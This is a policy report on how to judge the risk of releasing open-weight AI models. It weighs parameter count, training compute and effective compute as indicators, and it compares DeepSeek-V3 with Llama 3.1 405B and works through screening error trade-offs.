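# Alternatives to parameter count as indicators of release risk for open models

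## Open-weight releases and why model size was used to judge them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the model. The label "open source", which people often give such models, is therefore usually too generous. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface.

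Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine the model and check its developer's claims. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and a small firm can build on it without paying for a training run. But the weights also reach people who want help breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. A developer about to publish, and a government wondering whether to object, need a way to tell in advance whether a model is dangerous. Parameter count was an early indicator. Other candidates include the computing power spent on training, test scores, comparison with models already in circulation, the cost of running the model, the ease of retraining it and the content of its training data.

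### What publishing the weights does

With a closed model, much of the protection against misuse comes from the service around the model. The company can filter requests, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer can do none of this once someone is running released weights on a private machine. It doesn't receive that person's requests, so it can't filter or monitor them. If the hosting service adds the labels that mark text or images as machine-made, a private user can also leave that step out.

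Some safeguards remain after release because the developer has trained them into the weights. For example, a model may have learned to refuse requests for help with weapons. But anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could retrain its open models to get past refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Tse and colleagues note that further training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

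A developer also cannot take the release back. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open-weight models in 2024, and the *Background* chapter of its report gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. Mistral AI released that model over BitTorrent, a protocol that lets users pass files directly to one another, so no single party controls their spread. Even when a developer uses an ordinary hosting site, deleting the files there does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps working, and no one has to switch.

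This makes wrongly releasing a model a more serious mistake than wrongly withholding it. A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, but a release can't be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the consequences cross borders. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. The company behind a closed service can start with a rough judgment of risk, since monitoring may reveal errors, while a developer releasing open weights has to rely almost entirely on the initial judgment.

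### What the parameters are

Modern language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a parameter. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

A training program sets these numbers automatically. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each round of errors the program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on much less data, to make it follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do better at a task such as programming. Running the finished model is called inference.

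Distillation shortens this process by training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes cases in which about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. Distillation can spread abilities quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't advance the frontier by itself because it requires a strong model that already exists.

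Two models with the same number of parameters can use different numbers of them for each token. A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The size of such a model can therefore be given as its total parameters, which are all those in the file, or its active parameters, which are those used for a given token.

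DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count is about 18 times the number of parameters it uses for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers, 58 of which contain 257 experts each. In each of those 58 layers, one expert processes every token, and the router picks eight of the other 256. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the experts together have roughly 656 billion. The rest of the network adds about 14 billion, for a total of 671 billion. The nine experts used in each layer account for 23 billion parameters per token, or 37 billion with the rest of the network.

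### Why size looked like a good yardstick

One advantage of parameter count is that it is known long before anyone has to decide about a release, because designers fix it when they choose the network's dimensions, before training starts. Developers commonly announce the count, and outsiders can check it more precisely than most quantities in this field. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) recounts DeepSeek-V3 layer by layer from its published dimensions and reaches the announced total of 671 billion. One table, which assigns 7,168 numbers to each of the 129,280 tokens in the model's vocabulary, accounts for 926,679,040 of those parameters.

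Model size also used to rise with training computation, which is a more informative measure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes figures for eight versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The largest had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 1,400 times as much computation to train. Ranking the models in a family like this by size gives the same order as ranking them by training computation.

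The same figures include two DeepMind models for which the link does not hold. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which took slightly more computation than training Gopher. Once developers could choose between a larger network and a longer training run, parameter count reflected only the size of the network. It also omits fine-tuning and extra computation at the time of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to these two methods, rather than to larger models alone.

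Size also affects who can use a model. NTIA observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where a legal demand to take them down might work. A small model can run almost anywhere. This is a sound reason to consider size, but it complicates the case for regulating models above a certain size, because small models are harder to contain. A high parameter count may suggest more risk because the model is more capable, or less risk because it is harder to run, and the count alone can't separate these effects.

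### Parameters in American policy

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order introduced a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". It covered models that were trained on broad data, were useful in a wide range of contexts and contained "at least tens of billions of parameters". A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model that met these criteria belonged to the category even if its developer had tried to block users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

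Since a model had to meet all of these conditions, the parameter condition could only exclude models from the category. A large model still fell outside it if it lacked the dangerous abilities. A small model that had those abilities was also excluded because of its size, and the definition included no exception for such cases.

The order's wording was also loose. "Tens of billions" might mean at least ten or at least twenty, and the order did not distinguish total from active parameters. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives Mixtral 8x7B 46.7 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, so under a 20 billion threshold, whether the model qualified could depend on which count was used. The order's verb "contains" favors the total. NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion and counted Mixtral as a dual-use foundation model. Such a vague threshold is still odd for an indicator chosen for its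 precision. For the interim trigger for reporting duties, the order used training compute instead.

The order also directed the government to study models in this category whose weights were widely available. NTIA published the resulting report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report lists the parameter condition among its limitations, because many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its scope. It adds that size may not match performance, especially when comparing models that produce different things, such as text and images. Better designs and training methods had already let models below the threshold match older ones above it, and the agency thought the number of parameters needed for advanced abilities might keep falling, perhaps at an accelerating pace.

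People were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who never consented, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches* places those models "well below" the 10-billion-parameter threshold. A footnote mentions Stable Diffusion 3, a family of image generators with 800 million to 8 billion parameters.

The order's category seems to have been designed for weapons and cyberattacks, not abusive images, but the problem of falling parameter requirements applies to every ability on the order's own list. If a later model can do with 8 billion parameters what an earlier one did with 30 billion, the later model falls outside the category without being any safer. These limitations were among the reasons NTIA recommended monitoring over immediate restrictions, with leading closed models as one early warning of what open models would soon do.

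President Trump rescinded the order, including its parameter condition, on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers participate voluntarily, and the order contains no parameter count.

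### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 that December. Both models have far more than 10 billion parameters, so disputes about where to set the threshold don't affect them. Meta considered a mixture-of-experts design but chose a standard dense network because it is more stable to train, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The test scores below come from DeepSeek's comparison of the two chat models.

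| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 73.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 |

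DeepSeek-V3 has about two thirds more total parameters than Llama, but Llama has eleven times as many active parameters and took roughly ten times as much computation to train. V3 needs more memory, yet it is far cheaper per token at the hosted prices given in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025).

The test scores mostly favor V3, but the two models are level on MMLU. Llama also did better before fine-tuning on RACE, a reading comprehension test. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, which is a reason for some caution, although its Llama scores on MMLU and GPQA match the ones Meta published.

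The parameter count ranked the stronger model first, but DeepSeek's own experiments suggest that size doesn't fully explain the difference in scores. The company compared two fine-tuned versions of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, one of which was trained on reasoning examples distilled from the company's R1 series. The distilled examples raised the score on MATH-500 from 74.6 to 83.2 and the score on a programming test from 31.1 to 37.4, without changing the number of parameters. DeepSeek used the same technique on V3, so at least part of V3's strength in mathematics and programming probably came from something that parameter count doesn't measure.

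A regulator choosing one of these two models for closer scrutiny before release would pick V3 if judging by total parameters and Llama if judging by active parameters. Neither count shows which model could do more harm once its weights were public, or how much either would add to what people could already do.

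## What a release indicator has to do

Whether another indicator would do better than parameter count depends on what it should predict and how a developer or regulator will use the result. A number good enough to pick out models for a closer look may be a poor reason to block a release.

### Capability, hazard, misuse and harm

A capability is anything a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, which is as useful to an attacker as to a company repairing its own code. Safety engineers use "hazard" for a potential source of harm and "risk" for the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies both definitions to advanced AI. A capability becomes a hazard when people who would misuse it can get it in a usable form. Assessing the hazards of an open-weight model therefore means judging how it would behave after someone has trained away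 its refusals.

A hazard causes no harm until someone acts on it, or something goes wrong. For deliberate misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The paper then multiplies the harm from AI-assisted attacks by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public. It can exceed 1 for open weights, which people can copy, retrain and build into automated attack tools. This factor matters a great deal when deciding whether to publish weights, but by the paper's own account the evidence for it is the weakest in the calculation.

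Capability acts most directly on the probability of success. The paper assumes that an attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so the probabilities multiply. If each of four stages works half the time, about 6% of attacks succeed. If each works 70% of the time, 24% succeed, so a moderate gain in skill can nearly quadruple the number of successful attacks. But the number of attempts depends on how many people want to attack, and the harm depends partly on how well the victims have prepared. Testing an AI model measures neither the number of attempts nor the harm, so an indicator that describes only the model can at best predict hazard.

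Developers differ on whether to define thresholds by a model's abilities or by the harm it is expected to add. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk describes abilities, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

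Older industries often set limits on risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes direct estimates of risk as the ideal basis for deciding on safety measures, but still too immature to determine those measures. Until the estimates improve, release decisions will have to rely on indicators.

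### Three tests for an indicator

Measurability, the most practical of the three tests, concerns whether two parties can get the same number, how early they can get it, and what it costs. Parameter count does very well on this test because outsiders can recompute it from a model's published dimensions. Capability scores do worse. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's results, and that researchers use several competing tests for the same skill. Even a precise quantity may be hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute rules it examined, including those of the European Union and the United States, relied on figures self-reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

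An indicator also needs to be predictive, meaning that higher values should go with greater hazard. How well it predicts depends on the hazard and the models being compared. Parameter count was a fair guide within the GPT-3 family, but not for comparing language models with image generators. It also depends on how directly the indicator is related to the hazard. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more training compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so training compute is only a crude guide to risk.

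The remaining test is resistance to gaming, meaning that a developer cannot change the number without changing the hazard. Parameter count fails this test because a developer can prune a network, deleting parameters that contribute little, and keep most of its abilities. This test is separate from predictive value because past data may not reveal the problem. An indicator that predicted hazard well when nobody had a reason to manipulate it can lose its value once a law attaches duties to it.

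### The California report's classification

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 request to three academic and policy leaders for help developing the state's approach to generative AI. It defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and brings more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. The report sorts thresholds by what the quantity describes. The last column below applies its remarks on timing to open-weight releases.

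| What the threshold describes | Example for AI | Precedent in another field | Available before an open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Partial exemption from US injury-record rules for firms with at most 10 employees | Yes |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US air-pollution permits at 100 or 250 tons a year | Yes, often before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Yes, once training is over |
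| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | No |

By default, they advise choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, such as tests of the relevant abilities if the rule is meant to prevent misuse. They also advise considering when the quantity becomes available, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, they cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

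Bommasani and colleagues reject thresholds based on company size, because small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did. They also advise against using training compute alone. Text and image models, for example, need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms would force regulators to revise the threshold often. Training compute also doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. It is becoming harder to account for as developers shift computation from training to use and rely on distillation and machine-generated training data. They conclude that if regulators use compute at all, it may work best as an inexpensive initial filter.

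The classification helps show what a rule measures, but indicators in the same row can have opposite faults. Parameter count and a test of weapons knowledge, for example, both describe the model. Parameter count is easy to measure and predicts hazard badly, whereas weapons knowledge is more directly related to the hazard and much harder to measure well.

### Screening and deciding

An indicator might screen AI models to pick out the ones that deserve closer study, or it might decide whether a model can be released. Medicine has long separated these two jobs. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, an article on medical testing, describes screening tests as cheaper, quicker and less invasive than diagnostic tests, and well known to be imperfect. A doctor who gets a positive screening result orders a better test before operating.

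A screen has to be cheap enough to apply to every model, and it should miss very few hazardous ones. It can raise many false alarms, since each leads only to a further examination. A decisive test can be slow and expensive because it applies to few models, but its errors are much more serious. Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion about regulation. They argue that crude measures should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government, and that more exact measures can justify heavier ones. OpenAI's safety framework contains a screen of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's provision for "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability.

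Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank three measures of capability from least to most accurate and costly: training compute, general benchmarks, and tests for specific dangerous abilities. They would rely mainly on the dangerous-capability tests to decide which systems are too capable for open release.

Some tests can justify blocking a release much more easily than they can justify permitting one. Anterola and colleagues draw on an evaluation in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. An agent that completes all 32 steps has shown a dangerous ability, whatever later tests find, but one that gets stuck at step 12 might have gone further with better tools or instructions. Heim and Koessler note more generally that it is difficult to prove that a capability is absent.

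### A thousand releases

Suppose that developers propose 1,000 open-weight releases, of which 10 are hazardous. A screen flags 58 of them, including 8 of the 10.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not hazardous | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

The screen catches 8 of the 10 hazardous models, a sensitivity of 80%. But only 8 of its 58 flags are right, so its precision is about 14%. Precision is also called positive predictive value, which is a narrower idea than the predictive value described above. It is much lower than sensitivity here because hazardous models are rare. The screen wrongly flags only about 5% of the 990 harmless models, but that still produces 50 false flags. If 100 of the 1,000 models were hazardous and the screen made errors at the same rates, about 64% of its flags would be right.

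This is a respectable screen, because evaluators would study 58 models instead of 1,000 and find most of the hazardous ones. It would be hard to defend as a decisive test, because it would block 50 harmless models to stop 8 hazardous ones and still let 2 hazardous ones through. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing an indicator, because the screen sorts 94.8% of the models correctly, while a rule that never flagged anything would score 99%.

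The 2 missed models matter more when nobody can withdraw them. Suppose a lower cut-off flags 159 models, 9 of them correctly. It catches one more hazardous model but raises 100 more false alarms. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, for the delay and the extra study, a missed closed model might count as 20, because the company can withdraw it once abuse appears, and a missed open model as 500.

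| | 58 flags | 159 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models missed | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 50 | 150 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 90 | 170 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 500 | 1,050 | 650 |

The higher cut-off is better for the closed models and the lower one for the open models, although the test is the same. Doctors reason similarly. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, a review of diabetes screening, says they put catching cases ahead of certainty for severe, highly contagious diseases, but prefer certainty when treatment can wait or has serious side effects.

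Someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and using a standard formula can hide that decision. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) examines a common formula for setting medical cut-offs: the share of sick people caught plus the share of healthy people cleared, minus one. Using it assumes a relative weight for the two errors that depends on how rare the disease is. If 10 in 1,000 models are hazardous, the formula treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not the regulator agrees.

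A second, more careful test of the 58 flagged models would reduce the number of harmless models blocked. If it caught 95% of the hazardous models and wrongly blocked 5% of the harmless ones, about three quarters of the blocks would be correct. But it could not catch the 2 hazardous models that the screen missed.

Adding tests also helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how many tests a model must pass for 99% of the cleared models to be good. The calculation assumes that there are 100 flawed models for every good one, and that each test misses 30% of flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If the tests err independently, 8 are enough. If their underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, it takes 5,182, and together they reject more than 90% of the good models. Most models in the pool discussed above are harmless,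 unlike those in Pollanen's, but correlated tests are a problem there too. If one set of questions fails to reveal a dangerous ability, a similar set will probably miss it as well.

All these figures are hypothetical. Real ones would be hard to get because, as Pollanen notes, estimating a test's error rates requires models that someone has already sorted correctly into acceptable and unacceptable. Nobody has a list of 1,000 past releases sorted this way.

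### Valid measures and cheap measures

Measures that are easy to take tend to be only loosely related to the hazard, and closely related ones tend to be difficult to take or available late. Researchers disagree about what to do, and Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds three positions on compute thresholds: that they are desirable if regulators apply them well, that regulators should avoid them because they are poor proxies for risk, and that they are acceptable only alongside measures more closely related to risk. Bommasani, also a lead writer of the California report, argues that the field should work towards a shared view instead of leaving the question to individual papers. NeurIPS, the large annual AI research conference, would organize this effort through a standing working group, surveys and debates. The proposal is based on the Intergovernmental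 Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments.

The group would try to agree on how much predictive validity to give up for an easier measurement. Training compute can be measured reliably but may predict risk poorly. Usage statistics may capture risk well but are hard to collect, and the developer of an open-weight model may never see them. Bommasani suggests that a threshold combining compute with test results might improve on either alone.

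Researchers are the right people to establish how well an indicator predicts hazard and what it costs to measure, but they have no special authority to decide how many harmless models are worth delaying to stop one hazardous release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect different groups to tolerate different mixtures of false alarms and misses, and recommend that any threshold written into rules be open to change.

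The climate model also has a drawback, which Bommasani acknowledges. Critics say the panel's search for agreement favors expected outcomes, which are easier to quantify, and may play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which are the cases where an irreversible release would do the most damage.

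## Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Training compute depends on both the size of the network and the length of the training run, so it can be used to compare models like Gopher and Chinchilla, which were ranked badly by parameter count.

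### Counting the operations

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits the formula to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

The 6 is the approximate number of training operations per parameter per token. To predict a token, the network multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how changing each parameter would have changed the error. This takes about four more operations, because the program calculates the effect of both the parameters and the signals passing between layers. Running a finished model requires only the prediction step, so the compute formulas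 in *Meta-rater* (2025) use 6 for training and 2 for inference.

For the two models compared earlier, the formula gives:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Llama took about 11.5 times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Llama's total, but would include computation that was never performed because each token used only some of the experts.

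*UberWeb* (2026) also uses active parameters to estimate training compute for open models, and its estimates show that a much smaller model can take more compute to train. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, and training it took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-8B, a dense model one fiftieth as large, took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP because its developer trained it on twice as many tokens.

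The formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly the comparisons a network makes between tokens. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, counts all the major operations and reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 7% too low.

### Estimating from hardware

Someone who doesn't know the number of tokens can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips reached. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion per second. Real training runs fall well short of top speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

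*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training, so the run could have used at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, the total was 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the formula gives.

Errors of 7% or 16% hardly matter when two models differ by a factor of 11.5. Outside estimates are much less accurate when the developer publishes little. If an analyst knows only that the chips' efficiency was between 30% and 50%, and knows the training time only to within a factor of two, the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. Publishing the weights partly solves this problem, because anyone can then count the parameters, but no one can tell from the file how many tokens the developer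 used.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, because the compute used for the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but less reassuring for one just below it.

### The case for compute as a first screen

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best available tool for picking out models that deserve a closer look, mainly because it loosely tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called "scaling laws", between the compute used to train a model and its errors in predicting text. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

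The best evidence for this view is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which separates the sources of recent progress. Over the period it examines, frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while method improvements shared by all developers made training only 7.5 times more efficient.

Compute also has practical advantages. It is a single number that developers know early, because they plan a training run before booking tens of thousands of chips for it. A regulator could therefore require better security before training starts, when there is no model to test. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures.

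Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, if the training method stays the same, whereas a developer can much more easily make a model do badly on a test. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming a cheap rate for renting chips.

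In their provisional ranking of possible indicators, the authors rate training compute "medium" for its correlation with risk and "high" for both ease of measurement and difficulty of circumvention. Capability tests score higher on correlation with risk but lower on the other two criteria. These grades are the authors' judgments.

### The case against

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that training compute predicts risk too poorly to justify using it for convenience. Sara Hooker led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, whose *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents much of the same case to policymakers. Cohere had a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but the arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

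Some small models beat large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning and better network designs.

Most of these comparisons are evidence against using parameter count as an indicator, not against using compute, since a small model can have a long training run. The Falcon example is evidence against both. Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama-3 8B's 15 trillion imply 7.2 × 10²³, so Llama-3 8B is the better model despite using about a fifth of the compute.

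Heim and Koessler reply that training methods improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. This argument is stronger for the most advanced models than for the rest. *Secret Sauce* also finds that the compute developers need to reach the same capability differs by a factor of up to 61, and that better methods matter most below the frontier. Open-weight models have usually been below the frontier, so compute is probably a worse screen for them than for the leading closed models.

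Hooker also objects that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but a regulator needs to know whether it can help make a weapon. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably over a ten-billion-fold increase in compute. Other skills have improved erratically, and *Inverse Scaling* collects tasks on which larger models do worse. Many reported scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker concludes that the limits governments have chosen, such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, have no clear scientific basis. Heim and Koessler concede that the right level is very uncertain, but they would use the threshold only as a screen.

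Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. Hooker points out that two models trained with the same amount of compute get the same score even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. This is a good objection for closed models but a weak one for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away.

Cohere adds that risk depends on where people use a model. It compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. Risk does depend on where a model is used, but a developer publishing weights doesn't know where that will be, so no indicator available before release could account for it.

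Cohere's point about training data is harder to answer, because a model trained on harmful material can be harmful even if it was trained with little compute. Heim and Koessler themselves note that specialized biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, and that data quality matters much more to what such tools can do.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with tests for the risks they worry about, then examine the top 5% or 10%. This would keep the workload steady and adjust automatically as models improve. But it would select the same share of models whether that year's models were harmless or dangerous. The ranking may be a good way to assign inspectors, but it can't show that a particular model is safe to publish.

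*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy, but argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well, and that wrongly making a company register a harmless model only creates some extra paperwork. This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms, but it doesn't address hazardous models that fall below the threshold. For open weights, missing a hazardous model is the worse mistake. Low compute is therefore a poor reason to skip examining a model before release, even though high compute is a good reason to examine one.

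### Effective compute

One response to the problem of improving methods is to adjust for them. Effective compute is raw compute times an efficiency multiplier:

effective compute = m × C

The multiplier m is the factor by which a training method reduces the compute needed to match the performance of a reference method. If the method needs a third of the compute, m is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model.

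Small yearly efficiency gains quickly undermine a fixed compute threshold. The table shows how much raw compute it would take to reach a capability that once required 10²⁵ FLOP if methods became 2, 3 or 10 times more efficient each year.

| Years later | 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
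| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |

If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match the old capability after three years with one twenty-seventh of the compute. That model would fall far below a threshold still set at 10²⁵. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that thresholds must fall as methods improve, and that dangerous training runs might eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. But lower thresholds also cover start-ups and universities, which Heim and Koessler see as a reason to sometimes raise them instead.

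### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

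Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of around 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its 60× estimate by subjectively weighting the trends at different levels of capability.

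Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, including gains from training after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That range is too wide for a regulator to use in setting a threshold. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would need to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ at the low end of the range. At the high end, it would need to fall to 8 × 10¹⁹, far less than it takes to train even a small modern language model.

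The estimates vary so much partly because nobody observes efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual approach to the way economists measure productivity, which is to credit better methods with the growth that labor and capital don't explain. Researchers similarly credit efficiency with the improvement in capability that extra compute doesn't explain, so any mistake about compute or capability affects the estimate. Assuming that all developers are equally efficient at a given time, as Ho did in an earlier paper, also affects it. A critic calculated that dropping this assumption might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

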